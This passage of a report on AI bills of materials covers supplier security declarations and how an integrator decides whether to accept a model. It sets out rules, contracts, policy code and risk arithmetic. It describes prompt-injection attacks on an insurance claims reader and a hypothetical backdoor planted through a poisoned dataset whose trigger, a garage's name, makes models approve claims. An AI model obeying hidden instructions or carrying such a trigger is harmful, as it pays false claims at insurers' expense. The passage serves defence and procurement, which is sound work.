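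The Act gives the integrator a reason to ask for a declaration. From December 2027, the integrator must exercise due diligence when it builds other firms' components into its product, and must report any vulnerability it finds in a component to whoever makes or maintains that component.

### Federal purchasing in the United States

US federal rules loosened in 2026. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal purchasing policy, had directed agencies to obtain security attestations from software suppliers and, where appropriate, SBOMs. In January 2026 OMB rescinded those memoranda in M-26-05 and left each agency to decide what to require based on its own assessment of the risk, Morgan Lewis reports. An agency may now demand an SBOM for the claims reader or ask for nothing.

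A separate OMB memorandum, M-26-04 of December 2025, directs agencies that buy language models to ask for an acceptable use policy, model or data cards, user guidance and a way to give feedback. Its purpose is to prevent political bias in the models. Neither memorandum requires an AIBOM.

Medical devices are the main exception. Since March 2023, makers of devices that contain software and can connect to the internet have had to submit an SBOM covering commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software when they apply for approval. The Food and Drug Administration may refuse an application if its SBOM is deficient. As with CISA's baseline, a manufacturer could meet this requirement without describing how any model in the device was trained.

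The Commerce Department considered a similar duty for connected vehicles and dropped it. Its proposed rule, aimed at parts from China and Russia, would have made importers and manufacturers file an SBOM or HBOM every year. Firms objected that the information was sensitive. The final rule, which took effect in March 2025, only requires them to certify that they have checked their supply chains and to keep the evidence in case the department asks for it.

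### India's guidelines

CERT-In, India's national cybersecurity response team, included AI bills of materials (AIBOMs) in version 2.0 of its *Technical Guidelines on Bill of Materials* in July 2025, ten months before the G7 list. The guidelines also cover bills of materials for software, hardware and cryptographic components. CERT-In addresses them to government bodies, public-sector companies, essential services and software exporters. A foreign model supplier is most likely to encounter them as a condition in a tender or an Indian customer's contract.

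### Whether to require more

Friedman and Leiserson want governments to make AIBOMs compulsory in stages. In the first stage, a supplier to the government would have to keep an inventory of the software, models, datasets, tools and services in its AI products. It wouldn't have to share the inventory, but it would have to use it to answer questions about whether a newly discovered problem affects its products and whether they contain a certain component. Friedman and Leiserson point to the payment card industry, which already requires an inventory of software components without prescribing its form.

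Meanwhile, a working group of developers, buyers, researchers and agencies would agree on the contents of an AIBOM. Under the memo's model legislation, an official would have 540 days to publish the minimum elements, and government contracts would have to require AIBOMs within a further 180 days, or about two years in total.

Each half is meant to offset a weakness in the other. If governments required AIBOMs before anyone had agreed on the contents, suppliers would have to prepare a different version for each customer and would probably fight the requirement. Without a deadline, the working group could talk for years. And if governments stopped after the first stage, customers would have to write to every supplier after each discovery and take the answers on trust.

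Schnurr is more worried that compulsion could reduce supply. If suppliers find the AI Act's duties uncertain or excessive, they may refuse to sell to makers of high-risk systems, which would deprive patients, for example, of useful medical products. He recommends general principles with worked examples, and wants the duties for high-risk systems to remain limited to those systems rather than become standard for all suppliers. Apple, Microsoft and other companies gave support or input to the series that includes his paper, but had no responsibility for its contents.

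The EU set a date for the duties before the technical standards were ready and then had to move it, which supports Friedman and Leiserson on the order of events. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the text of the Digital Omnibus, explains that late standards and slow national preparations had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

The inventory is a modest demand, and it would work well for a backdoored release of open-base-8b. An agency could ask the integrator whether any of its products contained a descendant of that release and expect an answer within days. The inventory would help much less with prompt injection, since a supplier could keep a perfect one without ever testing its model. Without waiting for a standard, governments could add to the first stage a duty for suppliers to pass on any vulnerabilities they already know about. A plain description from the supplier would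 be enough to start with.

Although the G7 elements are voluntary, Morgan Lewis suggests that they may influence the standard of care, meaning how careful a court expects a firm to be, and that they may appear in contracts and insurers' questionnaires.

### Reasons for withholding information

**Trade secrets.** Developers spend heavily on choosing and cleaning training data, and a detailed record would help competitors copy the result. Article 53 of the AI Act protects trade secrets. Article 25 does too, but its protection oddly refers to paragraphs 2 and 3, not to the written agreements in paragraph 4. Schnurr, however, finds the same concern in the Act's recitals. Protecting trade secrets is a good reason to withhold details of how data was chosen and cleaned, but a poor reason to withhold known vulnerabilities. The insurance supplier can report 12 successful attacks in 1,000 without revealing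 how it selected claims. A buyer that needs information about the data itself can ask a narrower question. In Friedman and Leiserson's example, a European company that wants to avoid datasets collected without privacy protections could accept a certificate or an outside assessment instead of the full details.

A list of training data can become evidence in a copyright lawsuit. In 2023, Meta's paper on its first LLaMA models named Books3, a collection of pirated books, among the training data. Authors who sued Meta that July cited the paper in their complaint. Meta's paper on Llama 2, published the same month, described the data only as a new mix from publicly available sources. The public summary that the EU requires limits how much a developer can hide, but it doesn't remove the incentive to be vague. For security, an integrator usually needs to know only whether a particular poisoned version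 of a dataset went into the model, and a developer can answer that confidentially. The developer's lawyers may still object, because a court can order the release of confidential answers too.

**Help to attackers.** A declaration that includes the wording that worked on 24% of claims would help dishonest claimants. CISA's baseline lets suppliers restrict who sees an SBOM, as long as authorised customers get it and can load it into their security tools. The same arrangement suits a security declaration. The supplier can publish the kind of attack and its success rate, and send the wording only to customers. Keeping the wording secret helps less if the base model's weights are public.

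### What suppliers are willing to sign

Many open licences provide the model "as is", without warranty. If the declaration is just another file in the download, an integrator that relied on a mistaken entry may have no claim against the supplier. The contract should therefore name the declaration, give its hash, and state that the integrator is relying on it.

Some entries are much easier to enforce than others. Friedman and Leiserson point out that a mismatch between a product and its bill of materials can itself be a breach of contract. This works for hashes, file formats and the name of the base model, but not for an attack success rate. If the integrator repeats the injection test and counts 25 successes instead of 12, the supplier may have lied, or the integrator may have used a different system prompt. A cautious lawyer will advise the supplier to leave the rate out. The law thus encourages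 suppliers to give precise details about files but only vague information about behaviour, which is where integrators most need help.

False statements to the US government are riskier. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes a false claim for federal money can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. In July 2025 Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, paid $9.8 million to settle allegations that it sold federal agencies systems with security flaws and falsely claimed the software met cybersecurity standards. The settlement did not establish that the allegations were true.

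"Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance, so a supplier that avoids running a test so it can write "unknown" may still be liable. Friedman and Leiserson rely on this law and on contract law to keep suppliers honest about inventories that customers never see, but they say this works only if the requirements are clear enough. Because OMB withdrew the common attestation requirement, each agency's contract has to make the requirements clear.

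The integrator can make an honest declaration less risky for the supplier by limiting what the supplier promises. A clause for the insurance model might read:

> The supplier confirms that it carried out the tests listed in the declaration for claims-reader-8b 2.1, that it has reported all their results, and that it has listed every vulnerability it knew of on 5 October 2026. If it learns of a new vulnerability or finds that an entry was wrong, it will tell the integrator within five working days. A different result in a later test is not in itself a breach.

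The first sentence makes it a breach to run the test 20 times and report only the best result. The last sentence lets the supplier publish the 12 successes without guaranteeing that nobody will ever find more. The supplier promises to disclose only what it knew, so the contract should also specify which tests it has to run. Otherwise, the supplier could keep the promise by testing nothing. Morgan Lewis suggests that buyers of higher-risk systems also consider requiring an updated AIBOM whenever a model, dataset or other component changes.

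## Deciding whether to accept, mitigate or reject

A good contract gets the integrator an honest declaration, but the decision to use the model depends as much on the product as on the declaration. A model that approves 12 of every 1,000 claims that contain hidden instructions may be good enough to sort claims for a human handler but far too weak to release payments.

### The procedure in order

The cheap checks come first, so that nobody spends a week testing a model that the integrator would have refused anyway.

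| Step | What software can do from the declaration alone | What else the step needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Check the signature and hashes | Read the expected hashes | The files, and the signer's identity from the contract |
| 2. Apply refusals that need no judgement | Everything, once someone has entered the planned use | Nothing |
| 3. Match components against advisories | List the identifiers to search for | An up-to-date vulnerability database |
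| 4. Compare the supplier's test conditions with the planned use | Flag different hashes, tools and settings | A description of the product in the same format |
| 5. Retest what doesn't match | List the tests to repeat | The model, the attack texts and someone to run them |
| 6. Choose safeguards | Nothing | An estimate of the harm, and a person who can accept it |
| 7. Record the decision and what would reopen it | Copy the hashes and retest dates | Reasons, and a named owner |

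In step 1, the integrator should also check who signed the declaration. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group lists the author of a bill of materials separately from the model's producer, because they may be different parties. A valid signature from a scanning company doesn't commit the supplier to anything.

For the ordinary software around the model, free tools such as Dependency-Track do most of step 3 by reading SBOMs and VEX statements and reporting the matches. Their results depend on the quality of the identifiers. Radanliev and colleagues cite a review of 50 open-source SBOMs in which two-fifths lacked package versions, and without a version a tool can't distinguish the faulty PDF library from the fixed one. They also report that most components in automatically generated SBOMs don't appear in CVE or the national databases. "No advisory found" may therefore mean only that the search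 failed to match the name. For the model, the integrator should search for the base model as well as the fine-tune.

### A refusal written as a rule

CISA suggests comparing SBOM data with an organisation's own list of approved and unapproved software. A policy tool does this automatically and can also apply more general rules. Open Policy Agent is a widely used free one, with its own rule language, Rego. This rule refuses any model with a file that might run code when someone opens it:

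```rego
package model_acceptance

deny contains msg if {
    some file in input.model.files
    answer := object.get(file, "runsCode", "unknown")
    not answer in {"never", "on every prompt"}
    msg := sprintf("may run code on loading: %v", [file])
}
```

The tool reads the "runsCode" entry for each file listed in the attack-surface part of the declaration, and rejects the model if any entry isn't one of the two values the integrator accepts. One of those values, "on every prompt", is included to allow chat templates, which the integrator checks by their hash.

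If the supplier left the entry out, `object.get` fills in "unknown", and the tool rejects the model. A simpler rule that looked only for the answer "on loading" would pass every file with that entry missing. The rule above still passes a declaration with no file list, because there are no entries to check, so a second rule has to require the list. The integrator should also run the same rule on a list it made by inspecting the folder, since the supplier may have overlooked a file.

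An "unknown base model in a high-risk use" rule works the same way. It compares an entry in the declaration with one that the integrator fills in about its own product.

Rules like these are useless if developers can bypass them, and they usually can. Williams and Migues (2025), in *Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption*, interviewed 61 practitioners at nine companies with mature software security groups and scored each company on 73 security tasks, from 0 (not started) to 1 (fully in place). Preventing developers from bypassing the vetting of outside components averaged 0.14. Some of the companies first scanned a new component when it was already part of a production build. An integrator should therefore enforce the rule where the product fetches its model, so that a refused model can't load.

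### Where the supplier's test and the product differ

For the insurance model, the comparison in step 4 might look like this:

| Condition | Supplier's test | Integrator's product | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Original release | 4-bit copy | Retest |
| System prompt | Supplier's own | Integrator's own | Retest |
| Chat template | Hash c8f0... | Same hash | None |
| Tools | None | None | None |
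| Attempts | One per claim | Claimants can resubmit | Test repeated attempts |
| Language | Not stated | English and Portuguese | Ask, and test both |

Software can detect that the two system prompts have different hashes, but not whether the difference matters. Someone could read both prompts and form an opinion, but rerunning the 1,000 attempts takes less effort than debating the question. The compression would have been reason enough to retest even if the prompts had matched.

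The integrator doesn't have to repeat every test. If the product never returns free text to claimants, the integrator can postpone testing for data extraction through a chat window until the product has one.

### How many injections to expect in a year

Suppose the claims reader receives 20,000 documents a day, and one in 10,000 contains a hidden instruction. That makes two hostile documents a day, or 730 a year. At the supplier's rate of 1.2%, the expected number of successes is

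20,000 × 365 × 0.0001 × 0.012 ≈ 8.8

A filter that scans documents for hidden instructions and stops 80% of them would leave a fifth of that.

| Attack success rate | Successes a year, no filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2%, the supplier's result | 8.8 | 1.8 |
| 1.9%, the integrator's test of its 4-bit copy | 13.9 | 2.8 |
| 2.1%, the upper limit of the supplier's result | 15.3 | 3.1 |

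These are averages. With 1.8 expected successes a year, the chance of at least one is about 83%, if the successes are independent. An integrator that can't tolerate a single success shouldn't rely on this filter.

The share of hostile documents is the weakest number in the calculation because it is a guess. If it were one in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000, every result would be ten times as large. The integrator can improve the guess by searching a month of old claims for hidden text. At the assumed share, 600,000 documents should contain about 60 hostile ones.

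### A wrong label or a payment

Whether 8.8 successes a year are acceptable depends on what each one costs. Suppose the model only labels claims, and a handler who spots a wrong label spends €40 worth of time correcting it. Suppose instead that an approval triggers a payment, and the average false payment is €5,000.

| Safeguard | Wrong label, cost a year | Payment, cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | €350 | €43,800 |
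| Filter that stops 80% | €70 | €8,760 |
| A person approves payments above €500 | Not needed | At most €4,380 |

The integrator should accept the model as it is for the version that only labels claims, because the filter would almost certainly cost more than the €280 a year it would save.

The integrator should ask for a filter's false-alarm rate before its detection rate, because reviewing false alarms can cancel out the savings. If the payments filter wrongly flags 1% of honest documents, someone has to review 200 a day. At two minutes each, that is nearly seven hours of work, and a full-time employee may well cost more than the €35,000 the filter saves. If the filter flagged only one honest document in 1,000, the reviews would take 40 minutes a day.

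The payment limit is the better safeguard here because it reduces the damage from each successful attack, whatever the method, although people have to approve the larger claims. If the business insisted on automatic payments of any size, I would expect a sensible risk manager to reject the model for that use but keep it for labelling.

Some harms don't fit into this table. If a successful attack could e-mail one customer's medical records to another, nobody could undo the disclosure, and multiplying its cost by 8.8 would give a misleadingly exact answer. In that case, the integrator should remove the e-mail tool.

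### Why attackers undermine the estimate

Attackers learn from each other, but the calculation treats each hostile claimant as picking one of the supplier's 20 wordings at random. If they all used the one wording that worked in the supplier's test, where it succeeded on 24% of claims, the integrator could expect 175 successful attacks a year. These would cost about €876,000 without a payment limit and at most €87,600 with the €500 limit.

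Multiplying by the filter's 20% also assumes the filter and the model fail independently. Suppose the filter stops 80% of attacks because it recognises 16 of the 20 wordings. If the one wording that works on the model is among the other four, the filter stops none of the successful attacks, and the figure remains 8.8. The integrator should therefore send the attacks through the filter and the model together and count the resulting approvals.

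The share of hostile documents will also change. Once a trick gets a false claim paid, the people who know it will submit more claims, and they'll change the wording as soon as the filter starts catching it. A payment limit helps against this too, but an attacker can split a large false claim into many small ones, so the integrator should also limit the total paid to any one person.

The estimate is still useful for comparing safeguards and noticing changes, but an integrator shouldn't accept a model whose use is safe only if the estimate is right.

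### What to do about missing answers

An integrator should reject a model or dataset with an "unknown" in its declaration if a wrong guess could do serious harm and the integrator has no way to find out the answer. For example, if a system that helps set health insurance prices uses a model whose base is unknown, the integrator can't look up advisories for the base, trace its training data in a recall, or find out who was able to edit the weights. Comparing the weights with those of likely parents may identify the base, but if it doesn't, the integrator should choose another model.

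For many other gaps, the integrator's own work can replace the supplier's answer:

| Missing answer | Can the integrator fill the gap? |
|---|---|
| File formats, scripts, chat template | Yes, by inspecting the files |
| Attack success rate | Yes, and its own result fits the product better |
| Base model | Sometimes, by comparing weights |
| Training data | No |
| Who could change the weights or data | No |
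| Freedom from hidden behaviour | No, but the supplier can't answer this either |

If the answer to one of the last three questions is unknown, the integrator can limit what the model can do. A base model trained on unknown data is acceptable for the labelling version of the claims reader. It is probably acceptable for the payment version too, but only if the integrator limits the model in this way.

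The integrator should ask about a withheld answer before deciding. CISA also notes that organisations may consider errors in an SBOM when they assess risk, whether the errors come from carelessness or a poor tool. This is a good rule for declarations too. If the integrator checks the file list and finds it wrong, it should put less trust in the supplier's account of who could edit the claims.

The simplest policy, refusing every model with a gap in its declaration, would leave the integrator with little to choose from. Going by the records that Erfan and colleagues generated, a rule that required a named dataset and a safety risk assessment would exclude at least nine in ten popular Hugging Face models. Many of the largest commercial models would fail it too. A blanket rule would also penalise candour, because a supplier that writes "unknown" would lose the sale to one that writes something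 plausible.

### Recording the decision

The record should be specific enough that someone who wasn't in the room can tell when it no longer applies. For the payment version of the claims reader, it might look like this:

```json
{
  "decision": "accept with safeguards",
  "product": "claims-reader 3.2",
  "modelSha256": "5fa2...",
  "declarationSha256": "e07b...",
  "allowedUse": "pay claims up to 500 euros without review",
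  "safeguards": ["person approves larger payments", "injection filter"],
  "acceptedGaps": ["base model's training data unknown"],
  "decidedBy": "head of claims",
  "decidedOn": "2026-10-30",
  "reopenIf": [
    "weights, system prompt, template or tools change",
    "new advisory for the model or its base",
    "retest date 2027-01-05 passes without a new test",
    "two confirmed injections in one month"
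  ]
}
```

The last condition is based on the estimate. With the filter and the 4-bit copy, the integrator expects 2.8 successes a year, so two or more would occur by chance in only about 2% of months. Software can monitor the first three conditions, but the fourth will lead the integrator to reopen the decision only if somebody investigates suspicious approvals.

"Accepted gaps" looks like paperwork but becomes the most useful line in the record if the missing fact turns out to matter.

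### A recall one year later

Suppose that in October 2027 a researcher reports that someone planted 300 documents in a public dataset of vehicle repair notes. Models trained on it tend to approve any claim that names a certain garage. The integrator, which uses 200 models across its products, searches the models' lineage records for the dataset, by name and hash, and for anything derived from it.

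| What the lineage records show | Models | What the integrator does |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the poisoned version | 4 | Restricts them the same day, then tests them |
| Made from one of those four models | 3 | The same |
| Complete lineage without the dataset | 61 | Nothing for now |
| Training data unknown or withheld | 132 | Asks the suppliers, and tests the models in the riskiest products first |

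The search takes minutes and finds seven models that need immediate attention. It leaves 132 that the integrator can't clear. Claims-reader-8b is one of them because of its base model. Even the other 61 aren't entirely safe. Friedman and Leiserson point out that a dataset's hash can show whether it is identical to a compromised one, but a partial copy under another name would have a different hash.

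Real inventories are probably worse than this invented one. Snyk, a security company, analysed 3,044 corporate environments and, for about half of the organisations that used AI models, couldn't link the models to their datasets, according to Help Net Security's *Your enterprise AI footprint is about three times bigger* (2026). Nearly half of the companies had no declared models in their code and used AI through outside services and packages. A search of their own models would find nothing, even if a service they use depends on the poisoned data. Snyk sells tools for this problem, but its count is based on scans rather than companies' own reports.

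Because the researcher published the trigger, the integrator can now run a test that was impossible a year earlier. It adds the garage's name to 50 claims that each model normally rejects. If claims-reader-8b then approves 41 of them, the integrator knows there is a problem. If the model approves none, it probably doesn't have this backdoor, although the planted documents may have taught it something else.

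The integrator can't patch the weights as it would the PDF library, but it still has several options:

- It can limit the damage immediately by having a person review every approval, or by switching the model off.
- It can block claims that name the garage. This is a stopgap, since misspelt versions of a trigger often work too.
- It can search the past year's approvals for the garage and reopen the suspicious ones. This requires a log of which model version decided each claim.
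- It can go back to an older model, provided that model doesn't share the poisoned ancestor.
- It can ask for a retrained model.

The cost of retraining depends on where the poisoned data entered. If it was in the 50,000 claims, the supplier can retrain the clean base model on the corrected data, about 25 million tokens. If the base model's developer used the poisoned dataset among, say, 10 trillion tokens, repeating the training takes about 400,000 times as much computing. The supplier can't afford that and may not be able to persuade the developer to do it. It may have to switch to another base model, in which case the integrator has to repeat the whole procedure from step 1 for the new model.

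Further training to remove the behaviour is cheaper but has had mixed results in experiments. If the supplier tries it, the integrator should test misspelt and reworded triggers before concluding that the backdoor is gone.

A poisoned dataset is much easier to deal with if the product only looks things up in it. If the claims reader had used the repair notes as examples in its prompts, the integrator could remove the 300 documents and the problem would end with the next prompt. Friedman and Leiserson want AIBOMs to cover datasets used for retrieval as well as for training. The record should list the two uses separately because their remedies are very different.

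### Whether integrators use these documents

No published study seems to follow an AIBOM through to a decision to accept or refuse a model. There is more evidence for software, and most of it shows that firms produce SBOMs but rarely base decisions on them.

The most recent figures come from *SBOM Adoption State of Play* (2026), a survey by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, with 334 responses from the end of 2025. It found that 78% of organisations had started to adopt SBOMs, but only 7% had closed the gap between producing and using them. Only 14% used them when deciding whether to use outside software. Security and development teams were the main readers, at 34% each, compared with 5% for procurement teams. ENISA also reports that most respondents didn't know whether or how their organisation used SBOMs.

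One reason is that buyers rarely get SBOMs. For commercial software, 39% of the organisations surveyed never received one, another 39% rarely did, and 2% always did. Only 10% had made SBOMs mandatory in their supplier contracts. The respondents were mostly large companies, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act directly affects more than 80% of them, so use elsewhere is probably lower.

The nine companies that Williams and Migues studied averaged 0.19 for delivering SBOMs and 0.03 for using them. On the study's scale, an average of 0.03 means that one company had begun to look into using SBOMs and the other eight had done nothing. The interviews date from 2022 and 2023, so use may have increased since. The same companies scored 0.97 for automated security scanning, so they were not behind on security in general. Williams and Migues suspect that people still saw SBOMs as a compliance checkbox.

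The literature review *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025) found that most of the studies it covered reported that SBOMs were not widely used. It lists 18 papers on using SBOMs to manage vulnerabilities and only five on using them to assess components. Firms seem to find SBOMs more useful after they have accepted a component than when they are deciding whether to accept it.

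Most of the evidence on AIBOMs is about what people want. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) reports interviews with ten practitioners about how they trace AI components and what they expect from a specification. Friedman and Leiserson know of more than one major contractor that claims to use AIBOMs internally, possibly because it expects the government to require them. Neither source shows whether an AIBOM has ever changed a decision.

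The closest thing to a security declaration in wide use is a form with 23 open-ended questions that the GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments, asks AI vendors to answer. The form is partly based on IBM's FactSheets, and more than 300 public bodies have used it. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson et al., 2026) draws on 39 completed forms and interviews with nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. The agencies often wanted the forms for due diligence and risk assessment, while many vendors treated them as marketing or a harmless formality. The answers often lacked the detail on design and testing that a buyer would need to make a decision.

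The forms were still useful for starting a conversation, and Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using them that way, followed by tests or outside assessments. Vendors fill them in voluntarily and many are public, so vendors should disclose more in a private declaration backed by a contract. But the coalition's review mainly checks whether a form is complete, not whether the answers are accurate. An integrator whose policy tool checks only that every field has an entry would make the same mistake.
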